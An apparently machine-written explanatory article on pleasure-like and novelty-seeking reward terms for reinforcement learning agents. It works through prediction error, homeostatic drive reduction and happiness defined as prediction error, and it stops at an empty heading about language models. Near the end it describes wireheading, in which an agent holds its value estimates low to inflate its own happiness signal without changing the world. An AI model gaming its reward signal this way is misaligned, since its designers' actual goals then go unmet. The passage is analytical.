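# Pleasure and novelty-seeking as reward terms for artificial agents

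## Reward, pleasure and the drive for information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to increase the total of the numerical rewards it receives as it acts. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so its designer shapes its behaviour mainly by choosing the reward function, the rule that turns events into rewards.

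Designers of reward functions have borrowed two ideas from animals. The first is pleasure and pain, which psychologists have long used to explain why animals seek food and warmth and avoid injury. The second is curiosity, which leads animals to explore places that hold no food and people to stay up late to find out how a novel ends, for no obvious gain. A reward function can include a term modelled on either idea. A reward term is one part of the number that the agent receives at each step and learns to maximise over time. Pleasure and curiosity often lead to the same action, so distinguishing them takes some care.

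### How the agent learns

For example, a vacuum robot might move through a flat with a hall, a kitchen and, beyond the kitchen, a charging dock. Each place is a state, and each move between places is an action. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the dock, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step.

The robot maximises the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

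G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the next move, as 0.9 on the move after that, and as 0.81 on the third move. When γ is near 0, the agent gives little weight to anything beyond the next reward, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1.

The value estimate V(s) is the agent's current forecast of this sum from state s. For a robot that heads straight for the dock the correct figures are 1 in the kitchen and 0.9 in the hall. A new robot does not have them. It starts with 0 everywhere and corrects itself by means of the reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the value estimate had forecast:

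δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the robot leaves and s′ the one it enters. After each move, the robot adds a fraction of δ, say a tenth, to V(s). On the first trip, δ is 0 for the move from hall to kitchen. When the robot then rolls onto the dock, δ is 1, and the kitchen's value rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second trip, the move from hall to kitchen still earns no reward, but it produces an error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 because the kitchen now has a value. Over many trips, the value spreads backwards from the dock to the hall, and the errors shrink as the forecasts become accurate. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, cites substantial evidence that bursts of activity in at least some dopamine neurons of the midbrain signal δ.

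The reward and the prediction error are different numbers. After a thousand trips, the robot still receives a reward of 1 for reaching the dock, but its prediction error on arrival is close to 0. Surprise, in its technical sense, measures in bits how improbable an observation was under the agent's model of the world. An event with one chance in two carries 1 bit, and an event with one chance in eight carries 3. If a fair coin decides whether the robot gains or loses 10 points, heads and tails each carry 1 bit of surprise, but the prediction error is +10 for the gain and −10 for the loss. Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If the agent already believes a coin is fair, the thousandth toss still carries 1 bit of surprise but gives almost no information gain.

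The robot's owner measures success by a task score, perhaps the area of clean floor by evening. She hopes that more reward will bring a higher task score, but nothing in the mathematics guarantees it, and the reward in the example above is for docking, not cleaning.

### Paying for outcomes and paying for information

A hedonic term is a reward term whose size depends on how good an outcome is for the agent, or on the agent's own condition, regardless of what the agent learns, such as the point for reaching the dock. A novelty term depends on what is new, surprising or informative to the agent, or on what the agent can change, whether or not the outcome is good. Examples are a point for each room the robot enters for the first time and a point for each correction to its map. "Hedonic" describes what the reward depends on, and the reward is not evidence that the system feels anything.

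Much of the literature uses the terms extrinsic and intrinsic reward, which do not quite match the distinction between pleasure and novelty-seeking. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the founders of self-determination theory in psychology defined intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". That would cover dancing for pleasure as well as exploring. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) use a stricter criterion from Oudeyer and Kaplan. Under this criterion, an extrinsic reward comes from a function that does not change with the agent's earlier experience of the environment, while an intrinsic reward depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of their meaning.

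Hunger arises inside the body, yet Aubret and colleagues class the search for food as extrinsically motivated, so where a drive arises does not determine whether the motivation is intrinsic or extrinsic. Dayan makes the related point that the environment does not evaluate anything, not even food. Animals score food as good because evolution gave them internal machinery for evaluating it.

The inputs to the reward function are a better guide to whether a reward is external or intrinsic. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, an external reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. An intrinsic reward can also depend on the agent's internal representations and its model of the world. Suppose the owner installs the same reward function in a second, brand-new robot, and both robots roll onto the same dock with the same battery charge. A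 hedonic term gives both robots the same reward, while a novelty term gives the new one more. Some researchers, including Andrew Barto and Satinder Singh, see intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a continuum rather than the two separate categories this comparison suggests, and a single formula can mix both kinds of input.

The reward formula is often complicated or, with animals, unknown, and three tests then help. The familiarity test is whether the reward falls as the thing becomes familiar. The dock gives as much reward on the thousandth visit as on the first, while an unexplored room gives it only once. Dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli, and *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* reports that this response habituates once the stimuli are familiar, if no reward follows them. But a prediction error also fades with familiarity, even when the reward stays constant, so someone who measured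 only the error could mistake a well-predicted meal for a novelty that had worn off. It is safer to check whether the animal will still work for the thing.

The need test is whether the reward falls once a need is met. Many hedonic terms rest on a drive, the distance between the agent's internal state and the setpoint that the designer (or evolution) built it to keep. A robot with a full battery gets no reward from its charging dock until the charge drops again. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* quotes Baldassarre, who distinguishes two kinds of motivation on this basis. Extrinsic motivations follow the body's homeostatic needs, while intrinsic ones follow the level of skills and knowledge, which the brain detects directly. He adds that skills learned out of intrinsic motivation may have no effect on bodily needs at the time, but raise fitness later, when the animal uses them in long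 chains of action that do serve a need.

A reward that falls as a bodily need is met is hedonic, but this test misses hedonic rewards that never satiate, such as a point for every game won. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* points out that Baldassarre's version, read strictly, allows extrinsically motivated behaviour to begin only after the body has developed a need. That would exclude a diner who is full but orders dessert.

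Curiosity can also be sated. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes specific curiosity, the desire for one particular piece of information, from the restless exploration that relieves boredom. Specific curiosity stops when the answer arrives. The paper's example is a reader who finishes a gripping novel and goes straight back to the bookshop for a different one, since she already knows how the first ends. In the terms above, the reward for that book's information has dropped to zero, while the value estimate of the shop has risen. So a designer who sees reward fall after satisfaction still has to find out whether a bodily need was met or a question answered.

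The third test is whether the term rewards learning bad news. Suppose the robot can see through a window whether another machine occupies the dock, but can do nothing about it. A hedonic term gives no reward for looking itself. If it counts anticipation as part of the agent's condition, it rewards the sight of a free dock and penalizes the sight of an occupied one. A novelty term rewards either sight, provided the robot did not already know. Experimenters can run this test on people by offering them news they cannot use.

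### Good and bad news in a lottery

van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity or savouring?*, did so in four experiments at Radboud University in the Netherlands. On each trial the participant saw a picture of a vase with twenty marbles, some red and some blue, and a sum of money next to each colour. The computer drew one marble, and the participant won or lost the matching sum whether or not the screen then revealed the draw. Seeing the result could change nothing about the payment. The experimenters stressed this several times and excluded people who still believed that they could influence the outcome.

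The vase let the researchers vary uncertainty separately from how good the news was. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the possible outcomes, Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − EV)², where xᵢ is the sum assigned to each colour, pᵢ is its probability and EV is the expected value. With ten marbles of each colour, sums of 10 and 90 cents give an expected value of 50 cents and a variance of 1,600. Sums of 30 and 70 cents give the same expected value but a variance of 400. Making both sums negative turns the gamble into a loss without changing the variance.

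In three experiments, 34, 33 and 33 participants rated how curious they were about the outcome on a scale from 1 to 4, then had a 50% chance of seeing it regardless of their rating. In the remaining experiment, 34 people could choose to see the outcome if they waited an extra 3 to 6 seconds. These choices are less likely than the ratings to reflect politeness towards the experimenter.

People were more curious about gains than losses, with average ratings of 2.69 against 2.43, 2.99 against 2.29, and 2.82 against 2.49. They also chose to wait to learn the outcome on 55.1% of gain trials and 35.6% of loss trials. Greater uncertainty raised curiosity in all four experiments, for both gains and losses. An account based on pleasure alone can explain the preference for good news, but it has trouble explaining why people wait several seconds to learn how much they have lost, and why they do so more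 readily when the loss is less certain. An account based on information alone has trouble explaining the preference for good news, because outcomes with a variance of 1,600 leave the same amount to learn whether they are gains or losses.

van Lieshout and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty mattered more for good news than for bad, which would suggest one tangled motive in place of two. Only one of the rating experiments showed such an interaction, in fewer participants than the main effects, and a second method of analysis did not confirm it. They conclude that the drive to reduce uncertainty and the preference for good news operate largely independently. The independence is less secure than the two effects themselves. In the waiting experiment the 95% interval for the interaction ran from −0.01 to 0.43, which only just includes zero, although a separate Bayesian analysis gave moderate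 evidence against an interaction there too.

The size of the expected sum had a less consistent effect. It did not affect ratings in the first experiment. In the waiting experiment, people were keener to see large gains than small ones and less keen to see large losses than small ones, as expected if they savoured good outcomes and dreaded bad ones.

The participants were mostly women in their early twenties who played for cents, and the conclusion does not extend to information that people can act on. Van Lieshout and colleagues note that in other studies, where exploring can improve the payoff, people explore more when facing possible losses than when facing possible gains.

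### "Liking" and "wanting"

Research on food gives reason to split the appeal of good news, which the lottery experiments treat as a single thing, into two parts. Kent Berridge and his colleagues have long distinguished "liking" from "wanting", using quotation marks to show that these are technical terms. In Dayan's summary, "liking" is the hedonic value of something such as a food. Experimenters assess it in animals from characteristic movements of the mouth and face, and they associate it with a rather fragile network that includes parts of the taste cortex, the ventral striatum and the ventral pallidum. Opioids modulate it, while manipulations of dopamine leave it broadly unchanged. "Wanting" is the food's pull on behaviour, and it arises from the more robust dopamine systems. The two normally go together, but in addiction a person may keenly want a drug, to their serious detriment, when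 it no longer produces much liking.

Dayan's account of why an animal should have both starts from the problem of delay. Survival depends on the nutrients in a food, but the gut needs time to assess them, and by then the animal has done many other things, any of which might deserve the credit. He proposes that liking, which taste can trigger immediately, is an early estimate of the food's long-run worth that can be corrected once the gut has assessed the nutrients.

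In the mathematics, liking enters the prediction error as a guess φ about how good each state is. Leaving out the discount factor, as Dayan does:

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Tasting something sweet moves the animal from a state with a low φ to one with a high φ, so the prediction error is positive before the body has detected any nutrient. Because φ enters only as a difference, its contributions cancel over any round trip, and the agent gains no extra reward by going in circles. The guess φ affects how fast the agent learns but not its final valuations. Andrew Ng and colleagues devised this method, potential-based shaping, in 1999, after other researchers' bonus rewards had produced unintended behaviour.

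Dayan tested the idea in a simulation where food appears on 30% of trials and gives a reward of 1 unit ten steps later. Without the early guess at its worth, the value of the starting state rises slowly towards 0.3. With a perfect guess, it gets there much sooner. If the guess fades before digestion finishes, the value rises quickly, dips for a while, and then recovers.

Dayan then gave the simulated animal three foods. One was bland and nutritious (φ = 0, r = 2), one was very sweet but had no nutritional value (φ = 2, r = 0), and one was moderately sweet and equally nutritious (φ = 1, r = 1). The bland food gained value slowly and ended highest. The very sweet food gained value very quickly and then lost it all. The moderately sweet food gained value quickly and kept it. To his knowledge, nobody has run this experiment on animals, so the curves are predictions. He draws support from older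 work in which an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another directly into its stomach. The liquid delivered to the stomach appears to affect how much the animal then consumes more than the taste does. Some facts fit the model badly. Fructose, for example, can taste sweeter than glucose and is useful to the liver, yet it seems to produce little wanting after it is swallowed.

If Dayan is right, a plan to reward an agent with pleasure could mean two things. The pleasure could be part of r, which determines what the agent ends up valuing, or it could be φ, which only helps the agent reach those values sooner and is what an artificial sweetener acts on. A hedonic term, as defined here, is part of r.

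### Where the line blurs

Finding things out can be a pleasure. In *Curiosity and Pleasure*, Perlovsky, Bonniot-Cabanac and Cabanac (2010) gave 17 women and 15 men, in their early fifties on average, ten questions such as the meaning of the word "anamorphosis". Each person marked on a 140-millimetre line how curious they were, then read the answer and marked on another line how pleasant it was to learn it. Across all 320 pairs of marks, the correlation was 0.61. Correlations computed separately for each person averaged 0.59, so the overall figure is not merely due to some people marking everything high. However, the experimenters did not manipulate curiosity, and a prior interest in the subject could raise both marks. The study is therefore decent evidence that satisfied curiosity tends to be pleasant, but much weaker evidence that people look for answers because of the pleasure.

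In George Loewenstein's 1994 information-gap theory, curiosity arises when someone notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and the missing information is unpleasant, a kind of deprivation. The idea that not knowing is aversive is older, and van Lieshout and colleagues trace it to Daniel Berlyne and others. Their lottery cannot show whether people waited for the outcome because information is valuable in itself or because they wanted to be rid of the discomfort of not having it.

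On the discomfort view, curiosity resembles hunger, with a setpoint at which no questions remain open, and a designer could implement it as a penalty for uncertainty. This view has difficulty explaining why people seek out situations that will make them curious, which Ady and colleagues call voluntary exposure and count among the properties of specific curiosity. A reader who only wanted to be free of open questions would avoid novels. One who keeps reading them presumably expects the resolution to outweigh the discomfort of the suspense, so the explanation again relies on the pleasure of finding out.

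Brain recordings do not cleanly separate the two either. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites several reviews for the claim that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards run through highly overlapping circuits in humans and other animals. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the model that best captured people's choices in a reward-learning task gave new stimuli a higher starting value than familiar ones. This novelty bonus was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, where prediction errors for reward and for novelty overlapped. Shared circuitry is to be expected, since a brain needs a common scale to weigh a meal against an unexplored path, but it does not show that reward and novelty are the same. A novelty bonus of this kind works as an optimistic first guess that later experience corrects, and it is mathematically equivalent to the shaping in Dayan's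 account of liking.

Pleasure and novelty terms are most alike when the agent is rewarded for learning. *Causality in the human niche* describes a view in cognitive science that people respond more to how quickly their uncertainty falls than to the uncertainty itself. Getting better at predicting the world is plausibly good for the learner, and Dayan and Aenne Brielmann have modelled the liking for pictures partly as an improvement in how well the visual system fits what it is likely to see next. A reward for such improvement seems hedonic, but under the two-robot comparison it is still a novelty term, because a robot that has already learned the lesson gets no reward from seeing it again.

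### Narrow and broad hedonism

The word "pleasure" can therefore refer to very different designs, and whether pleasure alone would be enough for an intelligent agent depends on the design.

Under narrow hedonism, the designer rewards the agent only for outcomes, so the reward function contains hedonic terms but no novelty term. The agent can still explore. The vacuum robot will look into an unknown room if its value estimates give enough weight to the chance of finding a second dock there, a motive that van Lieshout and colleagues call instrumental curiosity. But the agent gets no reward for information it will never use, such as the exact size of a loss that is already settled.

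Broad hedonism counts any reward as pleasure, whatever the reward depends on. A robot that earns points for unexplored rooms is then seeking pleasure, and pleasure is enough for whatever reinforcement learning can achieve, more or less by definition. The remaining question is which pleasures to include. An argument that starts from the pleasantness of curiosity and concludes that pleasure is all an agent needs has switched from the narrow sense of pleasure to the broad one. The correlation that Perlovsky and colleagues found is consistent with describing people as hedonists in the broad sense, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine rewarded only with pleasure in the narrow sense would seek answers it had no use for.

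## Writing pleasure as a reward term

A hedonic term needs a number that represents how good an outcome is for the agent. Researchers have proposed using the reward itself, the fall in a bodily need, or how much better an event turns out than the agent expected. These numbers can differ widely for the same event. When the vacuum robot reaches its dock for the thousandth time with an almost empty battery, the reward is the usual 1 point, the fall in need is large, and the gap between outcome and expectation is close to zero.

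### The reward itself

The simplest option is to treat the reward as the pleasure. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this and use the word "happiness" for a different quantity. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, similarly counts bodily sensations such as pain, disgust and the satisfaction of eating as components of the reward, because they are hardwired signals whose meaning does not change. A designer who follows this view assigns each event a fixed value. Such a term passes the familiarity test and is all that standard learning algorithms need.

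A reward, however, has no natural zero. Daswani and Leike point out that a designer can add the same constant to every reward without changing the agent's problem. Suppose a robot that runs indefinitely loses 1 point whenever it hits the furniture and gets 0 otherwise. Adding 5 turns these rewards into 4 and 5. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, every value estimate rises by 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + …, which comes to 50. The robot chooses between actions by comparing their values, so raising them all equally leaves its behaviour unchanged. But if positive reward were pleasure and negative reward were pain, the robot would have gone from occasional pain to constant pleasure, even during collisions. Subtracting 5 instead would put it in constant pain, again with the same behaviour.

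This argument assumes that the agent cannot affect how long the run lasts. In the flat with the hall and the kitchen, reaching the dock ends the run. If the designer adds 1 to every reward there, docking from the kitchen earns 2, while driving around forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The robot would learn never to dock, as it would with any constant above 1/9. So a designer can ignore the zero point in an endless task but has to choose it carefully if the agent can end the task.

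Treating reward as pleasure also leaves open which events should earn a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an apparent circularity in theories of conditioning, which hold that animals seek reward but define reward as whatever animals seek. They propose starting instead from the stability of the body, which an experimenter can observe.

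### Pleasure as the easing of a need

Their theory revives an idea of the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. On this view, an outcome is rewarding because it meets a need. Keramati and Gutkin describe the body by a list of quantities, such as glucose level, temperature and water balance. Each has a current level hᵢ and a setpoint hᵢ*, and the drive D combines the distances between them:

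D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H stands for the whole list of levels, and the modeller chooses the constants n and m. The reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose that the agent's only need is food, with a setpoint of 10, and that n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square root of the fourth power of the distance, which is simply the distance squared. Two units of food have the following effects:

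| Food level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food earns a very hungry agent five times as much as a slightly hungry one, and a full agent loses by eating it. The difference between the two hungry agents comes from the exponents. If n and m were equal, the drive would be the plain distance, and two units would earn 2 points at level 4 and at level 8 alike. Keramati and Gutkin therefore set n above m and m above 1. (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory, write the function with the two letters exchanged.)

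Several other facts about animals follow from the same formula. Larger portions earn more reward, and rats do work harder for them, as they do when they are hungrier. A second need makes food less rewarding. If the agent at level 4 is also six units short of water, two units of food earn about 11.5 instead of 20, which fits experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The agent also avoids gambles, because at level 4 two guaranteed units earn 20, whereas an even chance of four units or nothing earns 16 on average.

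Older models multiplied the size of the portion by the degree of hunger, so the reward grew with the portion without limit. In this theory, the reward rises and then falls as the portion grows. At level 4, six units take the agent exactly to its setpoint and earn 36, but eight units overshoot it and earn only 32. Keramati and Gutkin list this rise and fall among the predictions that experiments could check.

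### Why it does not pay to starve

An agent rewarded for easing hunger doesn't gain by starving itself to make its next meal more rewarding, because the formula also penalizes getting hungry. The agent loses 36 points when it falls from its setpoint of 10 to level 4, and regains 36 when it eats six units. If the meal comes one step later and γ is 0.9, the regained points are worth only 32.4, so the agent ends up 3.6 points worse off than if it had stayed at its setpoint. If a designer kept the reward for eating but removed the penalty for getting hungry, the agent would gain by starving itself before meals.

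Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result, that the behaviour with the most discounted reward is also the behaviour with the least discounted deviation from the setpoint. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps. The total reward is:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign when the agent arrives at that level, then with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ when it moves on. D₁, for instance, appears as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives:

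total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting condition. The long bracket is the discounted sum of its deviations, and 1 − γ is positive, so the agent can raise its total reward only by making the bracket smaller. For example, an agent at level 4 that eats three units on each of the next two steps has drives of 36, 9 and 0. Its reward is 27 + 0.9 × 9 = 35.1, which matches the formula's 36 − 0.1 × 9. If the agent waits one step before eating, the total drops to 31.59. The published proof covers paths that end at the setpoint. Other paths leave a remainder that depends on the final drive, but discounting shrinks it towards zero as the run gets longer.

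The result doesn't hold without discounting. When γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is 0, and the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so the agent could nearly starve and then recover without lowering its total. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. But that conclusion depends on their definition of reward. An animal penalized at every step for deviating from its setpoint would have a reason to stay near it even without discounting.

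A little algebra shows what the agent is really working for. Dayan's account of liking used potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a guess φ to the reward and affects only how fast the agent learns. With discounting, the added term is γφ(s′) − φ(s). If φ is minus the drive, the reward for drive reduction splits into two parts:

D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

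The part in square brackets is pure shaping. The small penalty on the right, which the agent receives at every step spent away from its setpoint, determines its final behaviour. The large reward for a meal is mostly an early signal that those penalties are about to decrease.

Instead of shaping the reward, a designer could subtract the whole drive at every step. If death ends the run, an agent in lasting need would then gain by dying, because the penalties would stop. Under drive reduction, a constant deficit earns 0 per step, and an agent that starves to death first loses reward as its deficit grows.

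### Acting before the need arises

Minimising deviation over time sometimes means accepting a small deviation now. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent learns the same response, because warming itself at the cue partly cancels the later cooling. Hull's original theory could not explain this behaviour, since warming up when body temperature is already normal increases the drive.

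An agent can learn to avoid a deadly state, such as a body temperature above 45°C, without visiting it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their setpoint with no prior knowledge and could move one unit up or down on each of 1,500 trials. None strayed more than 61 units from the setpoint, and on average they converged on it. A long series of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely by chance, and each such step brings a punishment that makes the next even less likely. The simulation assumes that harm comes in small steps that the agent can reverse, so it doesn't show that a robot at the top of a staircase would learn to avoid the edge without first falling.

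### Taste and overeating

Food takes time to reach the blood, so Keramati and Gutkin calculate the reward from the food's expected effect, which is estimated from its taste and smell. This resembles Dayan's early guess. They support the idea with an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not a key that sent the same amount straight into the stomach. Yet how soon the animals stopped drinking depended on the total amount of water, including any sent straight to the stomach. The model accordingly bases reward on the water an animal senses, and reduces thirst according to the water it actually receives.

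The two can come apart. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for very tasty food, which the agent receives whether or not it is hungry:

r = D(before) − D(after) + T

In the earlier example, a full agent loses 4 points by eating two units. With a bonus T of 5, it gains 1 point, so it takes another helping. The agent behaves as if its setpoint had risen by T/(2K), where K is the amount of food in a helping. In this example, the setpoint would rise from 10 to 11.25. The bonus is the kind of raw reward that Daswani and Leike call pleasure. A designer who adds a flat bonus for charging to a robot that already has a battery drive should expect a similar overshoot.

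The theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity. Keramati and Gutkin name social rewards and novelty as cases it does not yet explain. A drive can also work against novelty-seeking in one respect. If evolution has made bodily states rarer the further they are from the setpoint, with probability proportional to e^(−D), then the drive equals the surprise of the body's current state, up to an additive constant. An agent that lowers its drive is then avoiding surprise about its own body, whereas some novelty terms reward surprise. But the two kinds of surprise concern different things, and one agent can have both terms. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin regard them as complementary, because rewards for exploring can help an agent find what it needs.

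### Agents built this way

The simulations from 2014 used a few states and actions. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) gave the same kind of reward to a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. The animal lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, each colour supplying a different nutrient, and it died if either nutrient strayed too far from its setpoint. A neural network controlled the joints directly, so the animal had to learn to walk in order to eat.

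After training, the researchers offered the simulated animals only food with a fixed and often unbalanced mix of nutrients. Biologists have run this test on real animals and found that they compromise in different ways. Three of these compromises appeared in the simulation, and biologists had already seen all three in locusts. Some animals eat until their total intake is as close as possible to the ideal. Others stop when the excess of one nutrient equals the shortfall of the other. Still others eat the right amount of one nutrient and ignore the other.

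The reward function was the same for all three patterns, and only the simulated metabolism differed. To produce equal excess and shortfall, for example, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues let the body convert a surplus of one nutrient into the one it lacked. They could also move an agent gradually towards ignoring a nutrient by giving the other up to 16 times as much weight in the drive. The experiment provides little evidence about why locusts have these habits, because the metabolic rules largely determine which compromise is best. It does show that an agent can discover a sensible long-term diet by controlling its joints, with a reward that contains no instructions about food. However, the reward combined the drive with small penalties for poor posture and effort, which were added to make training easier. The diet statistics also include only the animals that survived the test.

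According to the 2025 review, Naoto Yoshida and co-workers have also used image input to train agents with drives and have run them on physical robots, while Laurencon and colleagues have extended the approach to continuous time. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, set a target for the total reward itself. Their agent tracks the reward it has collected, which they call its stock, and uses it to choose each action. A single trained agent could then finish the video game Pong with any score the researchers specified within a range, whereas an ordinary agent would play for the highest score possible.

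A drive need not be limited to the agent's own body. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, of which only one, the possessor, could reach food. At each step the possessor could eat or pass food to its partner. In some runs the possessor could observe how hungry the partner was. In others, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

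D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The possessor did not share food when it could only observe the partner's state. Adding the partner's drive to its reward led it to share, even when it could not see that state. With both, the possessor passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry.

In a harder version, the possessor had to fetch the food along a corridor and infer the partner's hunger from its outward expressions. Runs lasted about 340 to 360 steps on average when the possessor only observed the partner, about 2,150 when it shared the partner's drive, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it did both. Although the partner's death ended the run, a selfish possessor had little reason to prevent it, because an agent near its setpoint has almost no reward left to gain. Information about a need does not motivate an agent unless the need also affects its reward, directly or through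 its consequences.

### Doing better than expected

Daswani and Leike define an agent's happiness as the reward prediction error:

happiness = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

They do not claim that the agent feels anything. Adding a constant to every reward, which was a problem for equating reward with pleasure, does not change happiness under their definition once the value estimates have adjusted. If the designer adds 5 to every reward and γ is 0.9, the value estimates eventually rise by 50. The happiness formula then gains 5 from the reward and 45 from the next state, and loses 50 from the current state, for a net change of zero. Doubling every reward doubles the happiness but does not change its sign. The sign can therefore show whether an agent is happy, but the size of its happiness cannot be compared with that of an agent whose rewards are on a different scale.

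The definition splits into two parts, where E stands for what the agent expected before the event:

happiness = [r − E(r)] + γ[V(s′) − E(V(s′))]

Daswani and Leike call the first bracket the payout and the second the good news. Their example is a passenger on a budget airline who receives an unexpected free drink just before the crew announces that the engines have failed. The payout is slightly positive, but the news is very bad, so she is unhappy overall. Under this definition, happiness can come from luck or from low expectations. A passenger who had been certain of a crash from the start would learn little from the announcement, so the free drink would leave her slightly happy overall.

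Low expectations do not always help, as a world with two states shows. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move to the second state for a reward of −1. In the second state, it receives a reward of 2 at every step. With γ at 0.5, the second state is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 and the first is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, so moving is the right choice. An agent that starts out slightly pessimistic about moving never tries it, and its happiness stays at 0 forever. A slightly optimistic agent moves and is unhappy for one step, with an error of about −1, but its error on the next step is about +2.

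That happiness fades as the agent's forecast improves. If the agent corrects its forecast by a tenth of the error at each step, its happiness falls by 5% per step. After 14 steps it is down to about 1, and eventually it is close to 0, although the agent still collects 2 points every time. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does. An accurate forecast is the average of all possible outcomes, so the outcomes above and below it balance. For example, a fair coin flip between 90 and 110 points produces an error of −10 or +10, the same as a flip between −10 and 10 points.

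They connect this with the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as winning the lottery or being paralysed. The theory explains this return but not why some people's usual level is higher than others'. It also implies that some agents are unhappy on average. Many learning programs forecast the rewards of the best possible behaviour but sometimes act at random to explore, so once their forecasts are accurate, they tend to receive less reward than they forecast.

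Broekens builds a theory of emotion on the same quantity. In his theory, joy and distress are positive and negative prediction errors about what has just happened, and hope and fear are the same errors when they come from imagining what might happen. In his example, a mother at the edge of a ravine with her six-year-old son is afraid because she can imagine him falling, while the boy is unafraid because he does not think ahead. Broekens does not count surprise as an emotion because he considers it neither positive nor negative.

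Daswani and Leike checked their definition against people's ratings of their own happiness. Robb Rutledge and colleagues had collected these ratings in 2014 through a smartphone game with 18,420 players. Each player made 30 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a 50-50 gamble, and rated their current happiness from 0 to 100 after every two or three choices. Daswani and Leike removed 762 players whose ratings never varied, which left 17,658.

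Their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings. A model that equates happiness with accumulated reward reached 0.59, and the model of Rutledge and colleagues reached 0.60. When Daswani and Leike let losses count for more than gains, their model also reached 0.60. They call the analysis inconclusive, and the design of the game explains why. The average trial was worth only 5.5 points, although players could win or lose up to 220 on a single trial. Players therefore had an expectation near zero, so the reward minus the expectation was almost equal to the reward. A game that gave a large, predictable reward every round would be a better test, since happiness should fade if it is a prediction error and stay high if it is reward.

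### A signal for learning but not a goal

The prediction error disappears once the forecasts are right, which makes it useful for learning but useless as an agent's only objective. Suppose the designer had the vacuum robot maximize happiness instead of reward. As long as its forecasts were accurate, it would expect a total of zero whatever it did, so it would have no reason to prefer the dock to the wall.

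If the robot could influence its own forecasts, the outcome would be worse. Daswani and Leike consider an agent that fixes its value estimate at the same very low number v in every state. Its happiness at each step is then:

r + γv − v = r − (1 − γ)v

In the two-state world, an agent that holds v at −10 gets 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 points of happiness at every step for staying in the first state, where the reward is 0. With v at −100 it gets 50, and there is no upper limit. Permanently low expectations therefore maximise happiness, but the agent has stopped learning and, as Daswani and Leike note, would take no sensible actions. This is a simple case of wireheading, in which the agent raises the signal without changing the world. They add that an agent that explicitly maximised its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner, and that researchers should instead ask which environments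 would make a given learning algorithm happy.

Happiness in this sense does not fit the definition of a hedonic term, because its size depends on what the agent already knows. In the earlier comparison of two robots at the same dock, the new robot has a large prediction error and the experienced one has almost none. The size of a novelty term also depends on what the agent knows, but the sign of the prediction error depends on whether the outcome was good. A larger reward can still include a comparison with expectations, alongside a term for the outcome itself.

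### Signals in language models that resemble pleasure and pain

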